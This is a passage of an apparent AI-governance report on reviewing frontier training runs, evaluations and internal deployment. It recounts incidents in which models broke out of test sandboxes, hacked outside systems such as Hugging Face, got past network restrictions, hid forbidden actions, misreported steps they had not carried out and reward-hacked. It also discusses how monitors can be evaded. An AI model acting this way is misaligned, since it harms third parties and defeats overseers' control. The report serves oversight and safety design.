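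*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations submit results to an outside authority before publishing them. That would be too strict for a small experiment such as a puzzle-solver. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) offers a better default for small experiments, sharing knowledge as widely as possible and restricting only the sensitive parts to vetted experts and authorities.

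Under that default, the puzzle-solver team can publish its paper and code immediately. If the frontier run shows that partial credit teaches models to alter their tests, the company should publish the warning soon, because other developers may be about to make the same mistake. It can keep the checkpoint private and take longer over the training details. Whoever approves the delay should record the reason, who may see the results and a date for reconsidering the delay, so that it does not become permanent through neglect.

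## Reviewing large training runs and tests of dangerous abilities

Developers count large training runs and tests of dangerous abilities as research. Both produce knowledge, and usually only a small team sees the results. These runs and tests still need a full review, because the model acts while people study it. For example, a model learning to use computers through reinforcement learning runs programs, installs software and sometimes reaches a network.

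Testing adds another hazard because evaluators remove a model's protections to find out the most that a criminal could get out of it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the highest settings and the best available tools. That version can be more dangerous than anything the company sells, and outsiders depend on the laboratory to contain it. Transformer reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared a failure of that containment to a test flight that crashes onto people who were never passengers.

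### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The most serious known case began as a routine evaluation in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that, while looking for answers to the test, the models got out of their isolated environment, shared discoveries through an unapproved channel, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

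According to OpenAI's technical report, the main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords to live systems. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) counted four affected accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

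Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about its own research network on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day, told Hugging Face, and made its role public on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unapproved channel and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm that staff traced to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared service. The responders closed the routes they knew about, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later. The leaders who handled the July problem did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

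Outsiders have examined only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June.

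OpenAI stopped the evaluation, shut down the research model and locked away its parameters. It is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a run.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. All three happened in exercises involving an outside evaluation partner, Irregular. Claude's instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

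In the worst incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application.

The models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but talked itself out of it. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The research model had also already broken in before it stopped.

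The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It started notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. A later assessment covered 481 million transcripts and described four incidents, all in the same partner's evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

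Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both an operational failure and two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep going, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also discussed a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions, so an accidental connection cannot explain every case.

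Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and built a detector for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the detector finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation and set rules for outside evaluators.

### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

Anthropic's third disclosure, on 9 October, involved less serious harm but a wider range of work. The models were mostly doing ordinary evaluations, and in one case a researcher was using Claude inside the company. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude submitted real forms, ran commands on a university's server and reached public data that normally costs money. Federal, state and local government agencies ran several of the websites.

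In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

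Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. It also moved some tests offline and ended others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. When the company tried its new detection tools on the reported cases, they blocked every one, but this is weak evidence that they would block new ones.

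The dates for the police tip come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

| Case | Harm began | Company noticed | Affected parties told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

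Both companies published within two weeks of noticing a problem, but noticing it took eight days for OpenAI, about three months for Anthropic's earliest incident and 72 days for the police tip. A promise of prompt disclosure would have done little for the people affected during that time, because the companies did not yet know about the problems. A reviewer should therefore ask who reads the records of a run, and how soon.

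### Impossible tasks and faulty rewards

A model that cannot finish its task may try something its developers never intended. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents share this cause, and a reviewer can look for it in advance. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their unapproved channel. In two of Anthropic's three July incidents, Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching its fictional target.

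Training can strengthen this habit through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model and found that complex cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common as the run went on. Anyone who had measured either trend during training would have had reason to distrust the model before its evaluation.

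Anthropic tested the connection directly by training a model on 80 real practice tasks that it knew models could cheat on, then putting the model through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out and attack simulated outside systems. Neither the original model nor the released Claude models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. This is good evidence that faulty tasks can cause such behaviour, although Anthropic chose unusually bad ones and does not think faulty tasks are the only cause.

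### High and Critical capabilities

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds, or levels of ability that require extra safeguards, covering three areas. A High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical capability could create unprecedented ones.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the laboratory work without people |
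| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

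OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model with a High capability. During development, such a model mainly needs security controls, such as protection against theft. A model with a Critical capability also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. If the company has not specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, it must halt development. As METR has argued, keeping a powerful model in the laboratory does not remove the danger.

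The July incident exposed a gap in this rule, the strictest for development. The rule did not apply to the models that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and had not designated any model as Critical at the time. A reviewer should not treat a rating below Critical as permission to run a model with weak containment, especially since OpenAI regards any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

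The rule had its first real test within weeks, when OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the July incident. OpenAI had promised in the framework to update it before any model reached this level, but the rewrite was unfinished and most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

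OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements, which it was still putting in place, and let other work continue. Whether this met the duty to halt depends on whether those requirements amounted to a Critical standard. That would be easier to judge if OpenAI had written the standard before it needed one.

### What OpenAI changed in August 2026

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run while it trained smaller models and tested its safeguards.

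Research that runs untrusted code now needs stronger isolation. OpenAI is designing its networks so that breaking into one part does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal systems. Its test environment had no direct internet access but did have a shared service for installing software, and this setup did not contain the models. The hypothetical reinforcement-learning run described earlier in this report had a similar arrangement, in which simulated computers could download software through a filter.

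Monitoring changed the most. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it ranked as riskiest, which was internal use of frontier models and the largest reinforcement-learning runs. It did not monitor all other training and testing that involved tools, and it did not have a monitor reading the models' reasoning during the July evaluations. The ranking was sensible in theory, but it left out the activity in which OpenAI deliberately gave capable models fewer safeguards.

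OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use of the model with tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning.

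The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble, or longer if the detectors are slow. OpenAI's Control Room works within seconds, but only once somebody gives the order. Anthropic's detector avoids this delay by blocking the action first, though false alarms will then interrupt more legitimate work.

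OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible but optimistic, because the company used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring. An earlier alert would also help only if people acted on it, and in June they saw an alert and let the evaluation continue.

The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. By then, it had designated Astra as its first Critical model and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In a new test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The difference is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test around a failure it already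 understood, so the result may not hold in unfamiliar situations.

Even the review at the end of research in OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, would have come too late for the July models, which did their damage during research.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference computing it covers. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its parameters, so the 20% applies to only part of the computing used in a training run.

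The hypothetical reinforcement-learning run uses 2,000 chips for eight weeks, or 16,000 chip-weeks, at $500 per chip per week. The model's attempts at its tasks use 10,000 chip-weeks, and updating its parameters uses the other 6,000. OpenAI warns that the cost of monitoring varies substantially, so the budget also needs a reserve.

| Item | Chip-weeks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's attempts | 10,000 | $5.0 million |
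| Adjusting the parameters | 6,000 | $3.0 million |
| Monitoring, at 20% of the attempts | 2,000 | $1.0 million |
| Reserve, in case monitoring costs 30% | 1,000 | $0.5 million |
| **Total** | **19,000** | **$9.5 million** |

Monitoring adds 12.5% to the original $8 million, or nearly 19% with the reserve. If the company cannot get more chips, monitoring has to use some of those planned for training, which would cut training by about 11%, before any reserve. The team should settle this before the run starts, because under pressure it may be tempted to save money by monitoring less.

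The table leaves out the costs of engineers' time, stronger isolation and delays. If all 2,000 chips sat idle during a two-week pause, the company would lose $2 million, twice the expected cost of monitoring the entire run. The chips can usually do other work, so the real loss would probably be smaller. Even so, monitoring looks affordable if it prevents one long interruption.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

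OpenAI paused some training while its written rules were out of date. Anthropic, by contrast, had removed a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The 2023 pledge committed the company to pausing training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told the magazine that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

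Version 3 of the policy relies more on published risk reports. Anthropic redacts parts of the public versions but lets its technical staff and some outside reviewers read the redacted text. These reports can show how the company judges a risk, but they do not commit the company in advance to stopping.

Anthropic has interrupted training several times. In February, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

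Anthropic distinguishes between slowing down alone for safety and slowing down across the industry, and wants a verifiable way for all developers to slow down together. Its argument about competitors has some force against a long halt to all training, but is much weaker against a pause of days or weeks in one run, which Anthropic has managed while staying competitive. Whatever a company thinks of a general pledge, it can write down the conditions for stopping each run before the run begins. Otherwise the people who most want the result will decide during the run how much danger is acceptable.

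### A checklist for a run

This checklist combines Anthropic's rules for evaluators with the weaknesses that both companies found. It applies to large training runs and to evaluations with reduced safeguards. The reviewer should ask for evidence of each item, such as a test log or a named person, rather than accept a team's general assurance that its environment is secure.

**Before starting**

- The team has estimated the model's abilities from its closest tested relative and planned for the estimate to be too low.
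- Somebody has checked the actual network connections, including those at any outside partner.
- Under close supervision and without internet access, the model has tried to escape from the environment and failed.
- Every task has a possible solution, or the model earns credit for reporting that it is stuck.
- The instructions list the permitted targets and actions. They tell the model "do not use the internet", which remains a clear order even if the connection is open by mistake.
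- Monitoring covers every part of the run that uses tools, and the budget pays for it until the end.
- A named person can stop the run at any hour without asking the project's manager, and has practised doing so.

**While the run continues**

- The team tests checkpoints at fixed intervals and tracks cheating, attempts to cross boundaries and unauthorised communication.
- A second person reviews alerts and faulty tasks that the team wants to dismiss. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about tasks as false alarms.
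- Staff who notice strange behaviour report it to the people responsible for security as well as to the research team.
- Any new tool, network connection or unexpected jump in ability leads to a new review.

**When to stop**

- The model reaches a system outside its permitted scope, even if it does no visible damage.
- Staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.
- The monitoring fails, or the team can no longer keep up with the alerts.
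- The model may have reached a capability threshold for which the company has no adequate safeguards.
- The same forbidden behaviour returns after the team thought it had fixed the cause.

**Before restarting**

- The team has preserved the records, secured the checkpoints and searched earlier runs for the same behaviour.
- The company has told any outsiders whose systems the model reached.
- Somebody outside the project has tested the repair and approved the restart in writing.

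## Approving a new model for use inside the company

Companies can easily miss the start of internal use because nothing marks it, whereas a public release has a date, an announcement and usually a system card. Internal use may begin when an engineer adds a new checkpoint to the list of models available to colleagues. The team still calls the model a prototype, but within days staff may rely on it for code and experiments, and it may be helping to build its successor.

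Some of this work is very sensitive. According to *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests, apparently with little monitoring. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a similar complaint from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that developers have often not deployed internal safeguards.

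*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025) warns that a company could unknowingly automate its research with a scheming model, one that secretly pursues aims of its own. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says that a misaligned or compromised model used this way might manipulate safety research, put weaknesses into code or poison the training data of later models. A fault in training data can pass into the next model without anyone outside the company knowing, whereas customers complain about a faulty product.

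### How far internal models run ahead

A company's public models are a poor guide to what its staff are using. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic to estimate that the company's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one between late February and late September. The points are on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The gap rises to 5.4 points after accounting for the weeks when Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable.

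Index points do not convert neatly into months, and the estimate covers only one company. METR also dated each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so the few people with earlier access were further ahead than the estimate shows. As an example of the gap in time, *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and that the public still had no access four months later.

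Faster progress widens the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones, even if the delay before release stays the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a company doubles its pace and still releases each model after four months, its internal models will be about twice as far ahead of its public ones as before.

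### Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early checkpoints could therefore go straight into coding agents that act with little human approval. The company changed this for Mythos Preview because the model had become much more capable during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company wanted to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company from inside its systems.

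For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of Claude Code and its other agentic tools, and gave access only to a small testing group. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They included:

- an automated audit, in which another model put Mythos Preview through difficult situations, and a variant that suppressed its awareness of being tested
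- tests of its ability to evade safeguards
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities
- measurements of how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning
- a replay of a week of real requests to the company's coding agents, with monitoring
- a review of its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own parameters or the company's most important cryptographic keys

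The team turned the results into a single recommendation. Research leaders, whose own work stood to benefit from the model, reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

The assessments found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals. It refused to steal parameters or keys even under pressure, and once told the user about a malicious instruction it had received. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without alerting a monitor, and could do more reasoning without writing it down. It also sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted proofs it knew were wrong. The team recommended going ahead, and general internal use began on 24 February.

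Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked it to end one evaluation, it ended every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's. It published a piece of internal work online against a user's wishes. In rare cases, it did something it appeared to know was forbidden and then tried to hide it. Anthropic admits that the 24-hour review caught none of the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in later monitored use. It also admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally.

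During training, the model had tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic's monitoring had raised some concern, but the company could not tell whether this kind of cheating would carry over to real work.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed the problem. The automated audit could not convincingly imitate very long tasks. Only a small group had access, so the model was used for fewer kinds of work than it would be later. The short deadline encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures, and nobody had rehearsed the tests on an earlier checkpoint. The company still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the agents that staff use.

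A day is short by the standards of other evaluations. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. More time would have helped Anthropic, but it probably wouldn't have been enough, because some of the behaviour was extremely rare.

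### Why a short test misses rare behaviour

Anthropic later found that, in monitored internal use, the model tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses). In less than 0.0002% of completions, it put confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open.

If the chance of seeing a behaviour in one case is p, the chance of not seeing it in any of n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For this to reach 95%, n has to be about 3 divided by p, which is roughly 30,000 cases at a rate of 0.01% and 1.5 million at 0.0002%.

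| Independent cases | Chance of seeing a 0.01% behaviour | Chance of seeing a 0.0002% behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 0.06% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 6% |
| 300,000 | Almost 100% | 45% |
| 1,500,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Anthropic's two rates are upper limits, so testers might need even more cases than this. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that testers recognise the behaviour every time. But 30,000 small variations on a hundred situations provide far less information than 30,000 different tasks, and testers who miss half the instances need twice as many cases.

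Another assumption is that the behaviour is as common in the test as in real work. Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions most often when it lacked the access it needed for a task, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. A test in which every tool works might never provoke this. The model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, and Anthropic found signs of this in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests.

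Long tasks make all of this harder. If each case takes eight hours, one copy of the model can finish three in a 24-hour window, so 30,000 cases would need 10,000 copies working at once. A person or another model would then have to check 240,000 hours of activity. Each long task contains many completions, which give the behaviour more chances to appear, but these completions are not independent. The thousandth step of a real project may also involve conditions that trigger the behaviour and are absent from the first ten steps, so testers who shorten the tasks to get more cases may remove the cause of the problem.

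A better way to save time is to make the behaviour more common, for example by withholding a password or breaking a tool on purpose. If this raised the rate to 1%, testers would need only about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. If they saw it, the reviewer would know that it exists, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

Reviewers can also use the formula to interpret a clean result. If testers find no incidents in n cases, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. A clean result in 3,000 cases could still occur with a rate of almost 0.1%, or nearly a thousand incidents per million completions. A report that the model "passed" therefore means little unless it also states how many cases the testers ran and how they chose them.

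### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar surprise with a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The company had already announced that this model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model.

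Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one evaluation, while looking for a faster way to train a small language model, it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to report results only on the company's internal Slack, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions to post results on GitHub. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its method publicly.

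OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. This leak was harmless and even useful, but a dangerous finding could have spread the same way.

In another case, the model got round a security check through a series of steps. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so controls that approve or block one action at a time were not enough. OpenAI paused internal access and made several changes:

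- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because its models had become worse at this as tasks went on.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has looked at it.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The replay is modest evidence because it covered only known failures, and the model did not always repeat them. But OpenAI used it only to justify limited access, and kept monitoring the model.

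The new monitor covered staff use but not the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion earlier that month. A company that improves its controls on staff use should immediately check whether its evaluations need the same controls.

### Whether staff use should be part of the test

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should follow its tests with limited use that it can monitor and stop. In a 2025 plan, Anthropic researchers similarly treated monitoring after internal rollout as a second line of defence.

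If 2,000 employees each prompt 500 completions a day, the company collects a million completions daily from real tasks, with real outages and missing passwords. A behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of completions would appear about 100 times on the first day, and one that occurs in 0.0002% would appear about twice. A 24-hour test by a small group is unlikely to match this.

But staff use then serves as the test, and each of those 100 appearances is an incident on a real system. Monitoring may detect an incident only after it has caused harm. Incidents can affect people outside the company without their consent, and employees may not realise that their ordinary work is part of an experiment. The method also works badly for the failure that *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes, because a scheming model would try to avoid the monitor. The 24-hour review had already found that Mythos Preview was better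 at hidden tasks than its predecessor.

Limited use is still worthwhile if the company limits what the model can reach as well as how many people use it. Fifty engineers who give the model access to the training code can expose the company to more danger than a thousand employees who use it to summarise documents. The company should allow only uses where it could detect any incident and repair the damage. It should not use early staff access to find out whether the model can be trusted with the company's training data or monitoring.

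### Safety cases, waiting periods and public release first

Anthropic's review held the model back for a fixed number of hours. A company could instead wait longer, or wait until the evidence meets a particular standard or the model is released publicly.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework takes the first approach. It requires a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It does not have to depend on testers having seen every rare behaviour. For example, the company can argue that an agent has no route to the training code, so it could not change the code even if it behaved very badly.

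Meeting the requirement takes staff time, and it comes too late for problems that start on a small scale. Google DeepMind also judges its own safety cases. The term "large-scale" needs a numerical threshold, as does "extensively" in SB 53.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a speed limit. He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human involvement. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants the law to make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait. Developers would also have to assess the risks before internal use, and the authorities could stop internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

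Anthropic is trying out a shorter wait of 14 days after training ends for models that advance the state of the art. During this time, staff may use a model for safety and security research if the company has found it safe enough for internal use, but they may not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time and has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

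A waiting period is simple to check and gives people time to study the model, but somebody has to use that time for testing. Using the model for safety research during this period would provide some evidence, because the company could observe it doing real work before it affects its successor. The boundary between safety and capability research will be hard to enforce, since an engineer who fixes a bug in shared training code helps both.

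It is also difficult to decide when the 14 days should start. Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into general internal use while still changing how it trained the model, and nearly all the significant incidents involved such early versions. If the 14 days start only when training ends, the rule also needs to bar earlier checkpoints from capability research. Otherwise a team could do the forbidden work before the waiting period begins.

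Brinton proposes the strictest arrangement, in which companies could use only publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders could then see what kind of model was helping to build the next one. Brinton also thinks this would ease the race between developers without much harm to their revenue or to the US lead over China. *Beware delaying public deployment* reaches a similar position for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research. Its main argument is that a model used to build its successor can shape the successor's goals, so checking the successor just before its public release is too late. Wide use would also give society more time to understand new abilities and prevent a small group from having sole access to them.

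The obvious objection to Brinton's rule is misuse. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. Under the rule, the company would have had to release it to everyone or do without it in research. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding back a model probably reduces misuse in the short term, but expects the benefits of public release to outweigh this in most cases. It says another drawback of public release could be larger, because rivals could use the model to speed up their own research or train on its answers.

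Brinton's rule would also remove a chance to learn about a model's alignment from internal work. *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges this but favors starting with lower-stakes uses rather than AI research. That seems right, and a company can do this without releasing anything. The rule could even make safety worse if it pushed a company to release a model early so that its researchers could use it. A ban on using unreleased models for capability research is easier to defend when the company can postpone both the release and the research.

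The company can combine these approaches because it does not have to start using a model everywhere at once. It could approve the coding agent's new model in four steps.

| Step | Access | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Twenty trained testers, copied code and no real passwords | Tests with broken tools and missing access, with the number of cases stated |
| 2. Limited use | Fifty engineers, with a person approving each change | The monitor catches violations that testers have planted, and 300,000 completions pass without a serious incident |
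| 3. General use | All engineers, with the same permissions | A safety case for the sensitive work, and the end of any waiting period |
| 4. Sensitive use | Code for training, monitoring or security | Regular review, with a separate decision for each new permission |

The 300,000 completions in the second step would support a claim that the rate of serious incidents is below about 0.001%, if the monitor works and the tasks are varied enough. A company could choose another number, but should do so before the trial. Mythos Preview's behaviour changed considerably between versions, so a new checkpoint should go back to the first step. The team can replay earlier tests to get through the steps faster.

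### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can judge these decisions only if they know that an internal model exists and what it does. SB 53 requires regular reports on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither this law nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what developers should disclose about that use.

The proposal covers models that do "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure, even if those models are also available to the public. This is broader than the usual definition of internal deployment, and sensible, because a public model with access to a company's training systems can do just as much damage as an internal one.

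| Category | Examples of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones, its scores on tests of AI research, and its share of the computing used to run models internally |
| Usage | Its tasks, how long it works without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and other controls, how the company has tried to defeat them, and results of tests for misalignment |
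| Governance | Forbidden uses, how many employees have access, what happens after worrying behaviour, and how often the company reviews its rules |

An outside reviewer would learn the most from the usage entries. "Staff use the model for coding" could describe an agent that suggests one line at a time or one that rewrites training code for days. The reviewer could tell these apart by the proportion of changes that a human expert checks.

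Testing the controls matters too. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders would have had no reason to expect these vulnerabilities if the developer had reported only that it had monitoring.

Companies have reasons to keep some of this private. Details about computing could reveal a new training run to competitors or encourage them to put more resources into automated research. A detailed description of a monitor could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. Information about how models are related could become public after a short delay. To limit the work involved, developers could report benchmark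 scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

This compromise is reasonable, but 90 days is long. In 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after general internal use began, and staff had already seen the most serious incidents by then. A short notice when a significantly more capable model enters internal use would be more helpful than a full report several weeks later. The notice could state the date, the kinds of work approved and whether the company's last published risk analysis still applies.

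### The dispute over Anthropic's February risk report

Anthropic put Mythos Preview into general internal use on 24 February, the same day it published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and a new risk report. The most capable model the report covered was Claude Opus 4.6, which was significantly weaker than Mythos Preview. Some readers asked whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview.

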